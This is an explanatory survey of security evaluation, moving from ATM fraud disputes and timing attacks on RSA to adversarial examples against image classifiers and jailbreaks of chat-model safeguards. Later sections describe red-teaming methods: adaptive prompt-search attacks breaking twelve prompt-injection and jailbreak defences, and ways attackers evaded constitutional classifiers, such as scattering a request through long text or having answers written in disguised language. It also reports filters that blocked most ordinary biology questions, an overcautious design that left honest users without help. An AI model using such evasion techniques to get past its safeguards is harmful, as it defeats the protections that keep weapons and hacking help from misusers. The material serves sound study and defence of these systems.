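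Such errors could put customers in court. Anderson's *Liability and Computer Security* (1994) describes the case of John Munden, a police constable who complained about six withdrawals totalling £460. His bank had him prosecuted for attempted fraud. Its technical witness was the manager who had written the system 20 years earlier and still ran it. The bank had investigated none of the 150 to 200 transactions that other customers had disputed. The court convicted Munden anyway. Anderson's *John Munden is acquitted at last!* (1996) reports that he won an acquittal in July 1996, after a judge ruled that a bank could not use its statements as evidence if it refused to let a hostile expert examine its computers.

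The class action failed. *ATMs*, a web page by the claimants' barrister, records that in May 1993 the banks formally admitted that they had to prove a customer had authorised a withdrawal. Anderson wrote the next year that, in practice, the banks thought it enough to state that their computers had been working and that they knew of no fraud at the time. They then argued that the facts of each case differed and got the action split into thousands of small claims, which victims lacked the expertise to pursue.

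### Who pays for a disputed withdrawal

American customers had a much easier time. In New York, Dorothy Judd sued Citibank over $800 in withdrawals and produced a letter showing that she had been at work at the time. Citibank produced computer printouts. In *Judd v. Citibank*, Judge Marmarellis (1980) refused to hold that a credible witness contradicted by a machine faces "an unmeetable burden of proof".

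Anderson credits this case with leading to the American refund rules, but Congress had already passed the main statute in November 1978. Under the U.S. Code's *Consumer liability* section, the bank has to prove that the customer authorised a disputed transfer. For an unauthorised transfer, the bank can usually charge the customer no more than $50, or $500 if they were slow to report a lost card. Customers who ignore a fraudulent item on their statement for more than 60 days can lose more. Carelessness with a PIN doesn't raise these limits. Benton (2025), in *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*, notes that this applies even to a customer who writes the PIN on the card.

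British bankers predicted that such rules would lead to a huge number of false claims. Anderson reports that customers' misrepresentations cost the average American bank only about $15,000 a year.

Most American banks encrypted PINs in software, while British banks bought security modules, even though it was the American banks that had to pay for fraud. Anderson concluded in 1994 that the modules were mainly useful in court, where a British bank could point to them when disputing a customer's claim. American banks would have gained only the protection, and most didn't think it worth the price.

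*Information Security Economics* adds that British banks also suffered more fraud. Anderson recounts in *Security Economics* (2012) that the discrepancy still puzzled him in 2000, when the economist Hal Varian suggested moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. British bank staff knew that nobody would investigate complaints carefully, so they became careless and some of them stole. The explanation is plausible, but a comparison of two countries can't rule out other causes. American banks in high-risk cities, for example, also installed cameras at their machines.

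When designers decide who pays for a disputed transaction, they also decide who has a reason to look for faults in the system. Under the British arrangement, customers had that reason but no access to the system.

### Finding a key with a clock

Attackers can also use an unexpected route to reach the very asset that cryptographers protect. One such route is a side channel, information that leaks through a device's physical behaviour, such as its running time or power use. In *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* (1996), Kocher showed how to recover a secret key by timing the computer that uses it.

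In RSA, and in a method for agreeing on keys called Diffie-Hellman, a computer raises a number y, which an eavesdropper can learn, to a secret power x. It keeps only the remainder after division by a public number n. A simple program starts with the number 1 and works through the binary digits of x:

1. If the next digit of x is 1, multiply the current result by y. If it is 0, skip this step.
2. Square the result and move on to the next digit.

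Some multiplications take slightly longer than others, depending on the numbers involved. The attacker records many values of y and the total time for each. An attacker who already knows the first few digits of x can repeat the program's work up to that point and predict how long the next multiplication would take for each y. If the totals tend to be longer when that multiplication would be slow, the next digit is probably 1. Otherwise it is probably 0. The attacker then uses the same recordings to find the one after that.

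The remaining steps add noise, so Kocher compared variances, which measure how widely the times are spread. If each of 127 steps adds one unit of variance to the total time, subtracting the correctly predicted time of one step leaves 126 units, while subtracting an incorrect prediction leaves about 128. In tests on a 120-MHz Pentium, 250 timings were enough for the correct prediction to give the lower variance in 88% of comparisons, even though multiplication times typically varied by only about 1%. The attacker can notice and correct a wrong guess because later predictions then stop reducing the variance. Apart from work wasted on wrong guesses, the attack took only about four times as much computation as the victim's own calculations.

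A security proof for the same scheme remains valid, because its game never gave the attacker a clock.

The obvious defence, making every calculation take the same time, is hard to implement because processors and compilers introduce variations that programmers don't expect. Random delays offer limited protection. In Kocher's example, an attacker needs 1,000 timings when the times have a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds. Raising the standard deviation to one second increases this to 10 million timings, which few attackers could collect but which cryptographers would consider a poor safety margin. Delays that long would also make the system very slow.

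Kocher preferred blinding, in which the computer multiplies the input by a secret random number before the calculation and removes the number's effect afterwards. The attacker then doesn't know which number the computer is working on, and so can't predict the slow steps. Kocher conceded that this doesn't provably prevent timing attacks, since a program deliberately designed to leak could in theory still reveal digits through its overall pattern of times.

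Cryptographers responded by both repairing programs and enlarging the model. In one kind of game, the attacker may also learn the output of a chosen function of the key, as long as the output is much shorter than the key. A scheme secure in this game tolerates any leak up to that limit, including leaks nobody has thought of. Engineers still have to show that a real chip stays within the limit. Lecturers at the University of Maryland, in *how crypto fails*, likewise recommend designing systems assuming that some information will leak.

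### Later evidence on Anderson's thesis

Enlarging the model to cover every possible attack gets expensive. Anderson argued in 2012 that designers can't defend against an all-powerful opponent everywhere and should find out what criminals actually do, much as Levchenko and colleagues did when they traced spam sales to a few banks.

Later data on software support his view that the mathematics is rarely the weak point. *Why does cryptographic software fail?* (Lazar, Chen and colleagues, 2014) examined 269 cryptographic vulnerabilities reported between January 2011 and May 2014. Applications that misused cryptographic libraries, the shared code that performs encryption, accounted for 83% of them, and flaws in the libraries themselves for the other 17%. These figures count reported flaws, not thefts, and they give an error in one application the same weight as an error in a library that thousands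 of applications use. Lazar and colleagues note that library flaws often have devastating consequences.

The attack that bank engineers had feared most eventually happened. In December 2017, someone compromised a key at Postbank in South Africa while staff kept it on a laptop during a data centre move. Staff were supposed to destroy all copies in front of witnesses, but a memory stick went missing. Between March 2018 and December 2019, thieves took 56 million rand (about $3.4 million) in 56,000 transactions, mostly from the cards of poor pensioners. Replacing the bank's 12 million cards cost a billion rand, about 18 times the amount stolen. The engineers had been right about which asset to protect and what losing it would cost, but the key leaked because staff handled it carelessly, as in many of the cases Anderson had collected in 1993.

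## Image classifiers and small changes to the input

For more than a decade, researchers who work on image classifiers have studied an attacker who changes the pixels of a given picture too slightly for people to see the difference. This attacker has proved extremely hard to stop, but researchers disagree about whether many real attackers behave this way. Such a mismatch occurred in banking, where engineers planned for expert codebreakers while thieves read PINs over customers' shoulders.

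### The discovery of adversarial examples

A neural network is a classifier made of many layers of simple calculations, whose weights an algorithm adjusts during training. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change to a picture that would make a network give a wrong answer of their choice. For an image x and a wrong label l, they wanted the change r that solves this problem:

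minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r in its normal range

Here ‖r‖₂ is the Euclidean length of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. An exact solution is hard to compute, so Szegedy and colleagues approximated it with a standard optimisation method. The method worked on every network and every image they tried. They got AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, to label pictures of other things as ostriches. The average change was about 0.65% of a pixel's range, or less than two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary digital image. They called the altered pictures adversarial examples. Biggio and colleagues demonstrated similar attacks in the same year.

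Random changes do far less damage than adversarial ones. On handwritten digits, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced the accuracy of two small networks to zero, but random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors in either. Even when noise made the digits hardly readable, a network classified 51% of them correctly.

Adversarial examples made for one network also fooled others, including networks trained on different pictures. Among six classifiers trained on the same images of digits, examples made for one caused error rates between 2% and 87% in another. This transfer lets an attacker without access to a model practise on a substitute.

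### Why many tiny changes add up

A linear classifier shows how invisible changes can have a large effect. Like the spam filters that add up word weights, it adds up weighted pixel values and compares the total with a threshold, here zero:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Suppose the attacker may move each of the n pixels by at most ε and wants to lower the score. The best plan is to darken every pixel with a positive weight by ε and brighten every pixel with a negative weight by ε. Pixel i then lowers the score by ε|wᵢ|, the most it can contribute, so the largest possible shift is

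ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε · m · n

where m is the average size of a weight. The limit on each pixel stays the same however large the image is, but the total grows with n. For example, let every weight be +0.02 or −0.02, and let ε be 0.01 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white):

| Pixels | Largest shift an attacker can cause | Typical shift if each pixel moves up or down at random |
|---|---|---|
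| 100 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 0.02 |
| 1,000,000 | 200 | 0.2 |

An attack lowers the score of a 10,000-pixel image from 1.5 to −0.5, which flips the label. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and leave the score near 1.5. In practice, classifiers with more inputs tend to have smaller weights. But even if the weights shrink in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of inputs, the attacker's shift still grows in proportion to √n. The effect of random noise stays constant in that case.

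*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) presented this argument and tested it on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Changing each pixel by 0.25 raised the classifier's error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The change is visible, but people can still read the digits easily.

To attack a neural network, they computed the gradient, which measures how the loss responds to a small change in each pixel. They then moved every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

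x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss at x)

The "fast gradient sign method" needs only one gradient calculation. On GoogLeNet, a large photo classifier, a change equal to the smallest step an 8-bit image can record was enough to produce a wrong label.

Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear classifiers. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found that networks are not linear between an image and its adversarial version, and are less linear in that direction than in a random one. The linear explanation therefore accounts for the fragility of linear classifiers with many inputs, but only for part of what happens in a deep network.

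### Training on the attacks

One defense is to train the network on adversarial examples with the correct labels. In early experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues, this reduced a digit classifier's error rate on one-step attacks from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size reduced it only to 86.2%.

Madry and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated adversarial training as a min-max problem. It is the worst-case objective with a particular set of permitted changes:

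choose θ to minimise E[ max over all δ with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε of loss(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

The designer chooses the network's weights θ, and the attacker chooses the change δ. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so the training program searches for it:

1. Start from a random change within the limit.
2. Move every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If any pixel has now moved by more than ε, bring it back to the limit.
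4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times, then train on the resulting image with its true label.

Adversarial training guarantees less than the formula suggests. The search may miss the worst change, and low loss on the training images doesn't ensure low loss on new ones. A designer can report only that the known attacks succeed on a certain share of test images when no pixel changes by more than ε. The network may still misclassify images altered in other ways, such as by large changes to a few pixels.

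### A guarantee based on random noise

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) offered a guarantee against every change up to a certain size, including changes that no known search would find. The system makes many copies of the image, adds fresh random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of each copy, classifies the copies, and returns the most common answer.

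Suppose the classifier gives a particular answer on a share p of the noisy copies, where p is more than half. An attacker who adds a change δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the distance ‖δ‖₂. If this distance is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the share can't fall far:

new share ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ )

Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The answer stays the same as long as the share remains above one half. That holds for every change shorter than the certified radius:

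R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

If σ is 0.5 and p is 90%, the radius is about 0.64. A change of length 0.5 would at worst reduce the share from 90% to 61%, which is still a majority.

Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour pictures in ten categories, consists of 3,072 numbers. Within a radius of 0.64, the attacker can change one number by 64% of its range, or all of them by about three brightness levels each. The radius doesn't cover every change of up to eight levels per number, the usual limit in adversarial training, because such a change can have a length of 1.74. It also doesn't cover large stickers or rotations, which usually change the image far more.

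The certificate guarantees only that the answer stays the same, so a wrong answer can be certified too. The guarantee also has a small chance of being false, often set at 0.1%, because the system estimates p from a sample of noisy copies. A larger σ increases the radius but makes the noisy images harder to classify. On ImageNet, a much harder benchmark with 1,000 categories, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of test images at a radius of 0.5. A change of that length, spread evenly over a typical ImageNet picture, moves each number by about a third of a brightness level.

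### Published defences and the attacks that broke them

Most proposed defences had no certificate, only good results against the attacks their designers had tried. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten detection methods from seven papers. One method added an eleventh category, "adversarial", to a network that recognised the ten digits. It caught 98.5% of attacks made without knowledge of the detector. Carlini and Wagner then ran the same attack on the network with the extra category, so that the search also avoided the answer "adversarial". The attack succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger than before.

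"Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected: Bypassing Ten Detection Methods" (2017) examined ten methods for detecting images altered to fool a classifier and showed that all ten can be evaded. Against attacks designed for them, five of the methods gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple images such as digits.

Other defences seemed strong because they left attackers without a usable gradient. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) studied nine defences from papers accepted at a leading 2018 conference. Each was said to withstand white-box attackers, but none had a proof. Seven relied on obfuscating gradients in this way, and Athalye and colleagues broke six of those completely and one partly, within the limits that each paper had set for attackers.

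Attackers could work around each way of hiding the gradient. Some defences cleaned up the image with a step that has no gradient. Since a cleaned image looks much like the original, the attacker can run the cleaning step but calculate the gradient as if the step had changed nothing. Other defences made random changes to the image or the network, and an attacker can average the gradient over many random draws. The two defences that didn't hide the gradient both used adversarial training. Madry and colleagues' version still classified 47% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under attack.

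Athalye and colleagues also listed signs of a faulty test. An attacker who is allowed to change the image without limit should always succeed, and one who knows the network's weights should do at least as well as one who doesn't. If a paper reports otherwise, its attack probably missed changes that would have fooled the network.

Almost no papers on new defences used adaptive attacks in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) checked whether this had made evaluations reliable. They selected thirteen defences from three leading conferences and circumvented all of them, mostly with simpler attacks than the original papers had used. A common mistake in the original papers was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues picked the defences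 to illustrate different ideas, so the result isn't a failure rate for the whole field. But they chose them before knowing the results, and most of the defences gave no protection at all.

Earlier researchers concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because each defence needs its own attack. By 2025, researchers had shown more than thirty published defences to be ineffective. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could build the attacks instead. Given each defence's paper and code, the best agent broke 21% of 51 real research implementations. The conference version (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) reports 30% for Claude Opus 4. AI models have improved greatly since, so a shortage of skilled attackers may soon matter less when researchers test a defence.

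### What robustness costs

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that compares defences by robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly when an attack may alter each one. It measures this with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Defences that interfere with a fixed attack can appear more robust than they are, so RobustBench restricts the kinds of model it accepts. It also invites outsiders to submit adaptive attacks.

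*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the leaderboard's figures with the accuracy of ordinary models, which robustness papers rarely report. The table shows the most robust model for each benchmark. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 categories.

| Benchmark and limit on each number | Robust model, unaltered images | Robust model, under attack | Best ordinary model, unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
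| CIFAR-10, 8 brightness levels | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 8 levels | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, 4 levels | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

On unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures, the robust model makes about 13 times as many errors as the best ordinary one. Part of the difference comes from network design rather than adversarial training. Across all 98 robust models on this benchmark, Bunzel finds an average gap in error rate of 12 percentage points compared with the best ordinary model, but 7.6 points compared with ordinary models of the same or a similar design.

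The newest model in Bunzel's data dates from 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) names a different model as the CIFAR-10 leader, possibly because Bunzel used only AutoAttack scores, while RobustBench also includes results from adaptive attacks.

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports a higher figure, 76.6% on CIFAR-10, for a randomised defence that doesn't use adversarial training. The test averaged gradients over 20 random draws, as Athalye and colleagues recommend for such defences. The thirteen defences of 2020 are still a good reason to wait until outsiders have designed an attack for this one before trusting the figure.

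### Who would play by these rules?

All these figures assume the same game. The attacker receives a picture chosen at random and may change each pixel slightly. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found these rules in well over fifty papers, many of which presented their work as a contribution to security. They argue that few real attackers face such limits, and classify attackers by what they are free to submit:

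| Type of attack | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given image, with changes no human could detect | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given image, changed in any way that keeps its content | Streaming a pirated boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks real to a human | A banned visitor in disguise passing face recognition and guards |
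| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content | Spam or malware |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

Some attackers have no reason to keep pixel changes small. Someone who pirates a boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen, because viewers want the match and don't mind poor quality. A spammer can design an image from scratch.

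Papers often motivate their work with the example of a stop sign altered to fool a self-driving car. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a vandal could knock the sign over or put a bag over it. Either attack takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Wind also blows signs down, so the car has to cope with missing signs anyway. A driver who wants to avoid speeding tickets would do better to coat the number plate with a spray that overexposes photographs. Subtle changes that fool only the software would fail as soon as a person looked at the picture.

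Pixel limits are also a poor measure of how visible a change is. Shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel is hard to notice but counts as a large change. Gilmer and colleagues showed how little a defence may cover by testing Madry and colleagues' digit classifier, which nobody had broken within its pixel limit. When they altered only the background around each digit, the classifier's accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also usually fooled the classifier, with a median of six attempts and no knowledge of the network.

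An attacker may not need to change the picture at all. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary pictures until the classifier gets one wrong. Adversarial training can make this attack easier. Based on the CIFAR-10 figures above, an attacker who submits 50 random pictures has a 22% chance of finding at least one error with the best ordinary model and a 96% chance with the adversarially trained one.

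### The case for small changes

Goodfellow co-wrote this critique but disagreed with part of it. The other authors hold that a defence should count as less secure if it makes more errors on ordinary images. Goodfellow replied that attackers care how common errors are, but also whether they can find one quickly, repeat it, and use it against many models. Adversarial examples often meet all three conditions. Designers should therefore estimate how often an attacker will be present.

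Suppose that an ordinary model gets every attacked image wrong, that attackers keep to the eight-level limit, and that all errors are equally harmful. Based on the CIFAR-10 figures, the robust model would then make fewer errors overall only if attackers supplied more than roughly 7% of the images. On ImageNet, with its four-level limit, they would have to supply more than 16%. Few photo-sorting services face that many attacks, but a filter for banned images might.

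Small changes also make it easy to test for a basic flaw. If a change is too small to matter to a person, the correct label stays the same, so researchers can test a classifier on millions of altered images without asking anyone to label them. A classifier that fails on these images hasn't learned to recognise objects as people do, whether or not anyone exploits the failure. Goodfellow and colleagues intended the problem as a simplified version of a harder one, and hoped that a solution would also work for the harder one.

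Gilmer and colleagues observed in 2018 that the best defences against small changes to the input worked by training directly on the permitted changes and didn't seem to help against other attacks. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes adversarial training as failing to transfer between threat models. Small changes therefore remain useful for studying how networks fail, but a better score against them is weak evidence that a deployed system is safer.

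### Carlini's account

Nicholas Carlini, who helped break many of these defences, gave AI alignment researchers a talk called *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. By his estimate, the field had produced over 9,000 papers in ten years and made very limited progress. The best scores on CIFAR-10 had risen steadily until 2020, and he had expected them to keep rising, but they levelled off over the next four years.

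Carlini easily broke a defence published at a top security conference. The defended classifier was 92% accurate on ordinary images. When he ran the designers' own attack, accuracy rose to 100% on the images tested, although an attack is supposed to lower it. He then changed one character in the code to reverse the direction of the attack's search, and accuracy fell to 5%.

His greatest worry was that image classifiers should be the easy case. The goal is exactly defined, and anyone who can train a network can use the same gradients to attack it. He said he could usually tell within two days whether an image defence works, but doubted that anyone could do this for a language model. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) similarly finds that automated methods beat human attackers on image classifiers, while people still break language models that automated attacks can't.

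Carlini acknowledged that researchers may have made the problem too hard by giving the attacker full knowledge of the model and control over every pixel. He advised his audience to choose problems that don't require solving adversarial examples first. He still defended worst-case testing for systems that face no attackers, because if a determined attacker can't cause a failure, chance is unlikely to cause it either.

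### Attacks on deployed systems

*"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) is the phishing-page study that Vassilev and colleagues recount. It compares research with what companies see in practice. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that real attackers mostly use simple tactics, such as blurring an image, and that security teams have therefore given defences against adversarial examples low priority. They want researchers to include an attack's cost in the threat model.

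The study supports Gilmer and colleagues, but it can't show how rare sophisticated attacks are, because it examined only uncertain cases. It would have missed any page optimised well enough to be confidently classified as legitimate.

Attackers may have more reason to use subtle changes now that AI agents browse the web by looking at screenshots. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which imperceptible changes to less than 5% of a web page's pixels misled agents in 67% of attempts. Giving an agent more time to reflect or explore alternatives made some attacks more successful. This was a laboratory test, so it doesn't show that criminals use the method. But a seller could plausibly want a product photo that looks normal to shoppers and steers their agents. This case is closer to the standard rules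 than the stop sign is. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* concludes that no existing defence is satisfactory for deployed systems that process both images and text.

Designers can also add protection outside the classifier. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of Apple's face unlock, which checks a depth map of the face as well as a picture. An attacker therefore needs more than a photograph of the owner, although people have still fooled the system.

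## Safeguards on chat models

The person attacking a chat model is often one of its users. Models learn dangerous information from their training text, and developers add safeguards to stop them from sharing it with someone who wants to build a weapon or break into a computer network. A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets around these safeguards. Developers often test a safeguard on published jailbreaks and assume that it will stop new ones too. Designers of image defences made the same assumption, and adaptive attacks broke most of those defences.

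### Refusal training, instructions and filters

Refusal training is a form of fine-tuning in which the developer rewards the model for declining harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The model has to generalise from the requests it was trained on, so it may comply with a harmful request that looks unlike any of them.

Developers also write instructions, placed before the conversation, that tell the model what to refuse. They can change these in minutes, but the model receives them as text, like the user's message, and a user can write text that overrides them.

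Filters are classifiers separate from the chat model. An input filter checks the prompt before the model answers, and an output filter checks the answer before the user sees it. A user who talks the model into answering still has to get past the filters, and the developer can retrain them without changing the model.

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) describes a model that combines all of these safeguards. Claude Fable 5.1, the public version, has strict filters for biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 is the same model with looser filters, for vetted users. In tests, Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Adding the instructions Anthropic uses on its chat website improved the results.

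### Twelve defences against an attacker who adapts

*The Attacker Moves Second*, which appeared in October 2025 and at the USENIX Security conference in 2026, retested twelve published defences. Most had originally reported attack success rates near zero, measured with a fixed list of old attacks or with weak automated ones. The researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, instead chose an attack for each defence and tuned it. Every attack repeated the same loop:

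1. Propose some candidate prompts.
2. Try them on the defended system and score the results.
3. Select the most promising ones.
4. Use them to produce better candidates.

In some tests, a language model proposed the prompts, and reinforcement learning adjusted that model according to the scores. The model had 32 sessions of five tries for each target. In other tests, a language model rewrote the best earlier attempts, with a limit of 800 queries per target. The researchers assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all.

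| Kind of defence | Defences | Result of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Succeeded on at least 95% of targets |
| Training | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | Succeeded on at least 96% |
| Filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Succeeded on at least 90%, except PIGuard (71%) |
| Secrets hidden from the attacker | Data Sentinel, MELON | Bypassed Data Sentinel every time and MELON on 95% |

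These rates count targets, so an attack that fails 50 times and then works counts as a success. The results also vary with the model behind the defence. The table's figures for filters come from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-5 Mini was harder to attack. But the GPT-5 Mini results also show most clearly why old attacks make a poor test. Without any added defence, the model resisted the fixed attack on every target, but the adaptive search then succeeded on 75% of them.

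Keeping MELON's design secret helped a little. The search succeeded on 76% of targets when the attacker knew nothing about the defence, and on 95% when the attacker knew how it worked.

Only RPO and Circuit Breakers were tested against a malicious user, and the attack succeeded on 98% and 100% of harmful requests respectively. The other ten tests concerned prompt injection, where the attacker is a third party. The evidence on jailbreaks therefore comes from only two of the twelve tests, though neither favours the defender. Some filters also made the system much less useful. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of ordinary tasks without a defence, but 39% with either Protect AI or PIGuard.

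### People compared with automated search

The researchers also ran a prompt injection contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios where a comparison was possible, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of them. This exaggerates the human advantage because it compares one run of the search with up to several hundred people. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

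Success per submission was far lower. Against one version of Gemini, 11.1% of submissions worked without a defence and 0.4% worked against MELON. MELON therefore seems to have raised the number of submissions needed per success about 28-fold, although it did not stop every attack. Against another version, 23.8% of submissions worked with PromptGuard and 9.3% worked without it, though the filter is unlikely to have helped the attackers. Participants chose which challenges to work on and how often to submit, so differences in their skill and effort could explain either result.

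### Constitutional classifiers

Anthropic's filters, which were not among the twelve, have held up much better. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) set out to stop universal jailbreaks, which work on the vast majority of harmful questions in a field. They reasoned that a novice who wants to make a chemical weapon needs detailed answers to many questions and can't tell which answers are wrong, so a jailbreak that unlocks only one answer is much less useful.

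To train the filters, the researchers wrote a "constitution" listing permitted and forbidden kinds of content. It permits explanations of the properties of household chemicals, for example, but forbids instructions for purifying restricted ones. A language model then wrote requests and answers of each kind. The researchers translated and rephrased these and applied known jailbreak methods to them, then trained an input filter and an output filter on the results. The output filter updates its estimate of whether the answer is harmful after every token, so it can stop an answer partway through.

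They invited 405 people to try to make a prototype answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and offered up to $15,000. Participants spent more than 3,000 hours attacking it. Nobody got all ten questions answered in even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. The most that anyone got answered in about the same detail as an unguarded model was six. One apparent universal jailbreak was caused by a server error that let through up to 128 tokens after the filter had flagged the answer. The error was outside the part that the designers had set out to test, as were the weaknesses behind many of the cash machine thefts that Anderson described.

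The prototype refused far too many harmless requests. A later version raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7% more computing power. In an automated test, it blocked over 95% of a set of new jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the unguarded model. The 3,000 hours of human attacks were against the prototype, not the later version with the low refusal rate.

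### Making the filters cheaper

Further testing found universal jailbreaks against filters of this design. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes two weaknesses. Attackers could scatter a request through a long harmless text, or have the model answer in disguised language that seemed harmless when the answer was checked without the question. Cunningham and colleagues therefore built a filter that checks the answer together with the question. This filter took more computation to run, so they then put a small filter in front of it to pick out suspicious conversations.

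In the final version, that first check is done by a linear probe, a simple classifier that estimates the probability of harm from the guarded model's activations, the thousands of internal numbers it computes as it writes each token. The probe needs very little extra computation because the model produces these activations anyway. For one open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger filter, and the system uses a weighted average of the two scores to decide whether to block.

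Paid attackers tried to get eight questions answered. A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it produced answers to more than five of them that scored at least half as high as an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Computing cost (first system = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
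| One filter for question and answer | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small filter, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a filter | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final system clearly saves compute, but the gain in security is less certain. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it. One of them found a high-risk jailbreak after 30 hours, but nobody found one that got the model to answer all eight questions in enough detail. If the final system were no harder to break than the first, there would still be about a 12% chance of seeing so few successes in 198,000 independent attempts. The questions and rewards also changed between some rounds.

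Another reason for caution is that a universal jailbreak may exist even when a contest finds none. No participant in the paid programme found a jailbreak that got the third system to answer all eight questions, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

### The latest models and wrongly blocked users

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with filters of this type. SC Media reports that a public contest of about 100,000 attempts and 1,000 hours produced no universal jailbreaks and two that worked on specific tasks. Anthropic also had an automated attacker try to get help with hacking. The attacker had 400 turns and could go back and try again whenever a filter blocked it. It succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5, compared with 56.6% against the older Claude Opus 4.8. Most of the tasks were simple, and Anthropic said it had seen no successes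 on more realistic ones.

The September system card reports that Fable 5.1's filters caught every harmful example in a test of cybersecurity requests. That test uses a fixed set of examples, so it mainly shows that the filters cover the intended topics. Anthropic judges that jailbreaking the safeguards is "extremely difficult, though not impossible", and has found no jailbreak of critical severity. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same division between a filtered public model and a less restricted one for organisations that apply.

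Filters this strict block many honest users. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. In August, it rewrote the filter's constitution and retrained the filter, which cut blocked biology requests by about 85%. Fable 5 still could not help with professional biology research or drug development. When the filter blocks a request, a weaker model answers it, so a false alarm harms the user less than a refusal would.

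An average refusal rate can hide this burden. Suppose a filter refuses 0.05% of all requests, and 1% of requests are about biology. If all the refused requests are about biology, the filter refuses 5% of biology requests, while most other users never notice it.

### What a higher cost buys

A cryptographer would not call any of these systems secure. *The Attacker Moves Second* points out that a defence offers no security in the cryptographic sense if a cluster of ordinary processors can break it in a day. A company deciding whether to release a model also needs to know how much an attack costs and what the attacker gains from it.

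Failed attempts can expose the attacker. Suppose each attempt carries a 1% chance that the provider notices and closes the account. An attacker who needs 1,000 attempts will lose about ten accounts, which is only a nuisance, but one who needs 198,000 will lose about 2,000. Someone who alters an image on their own computer runs no such risk until the attack is ready.

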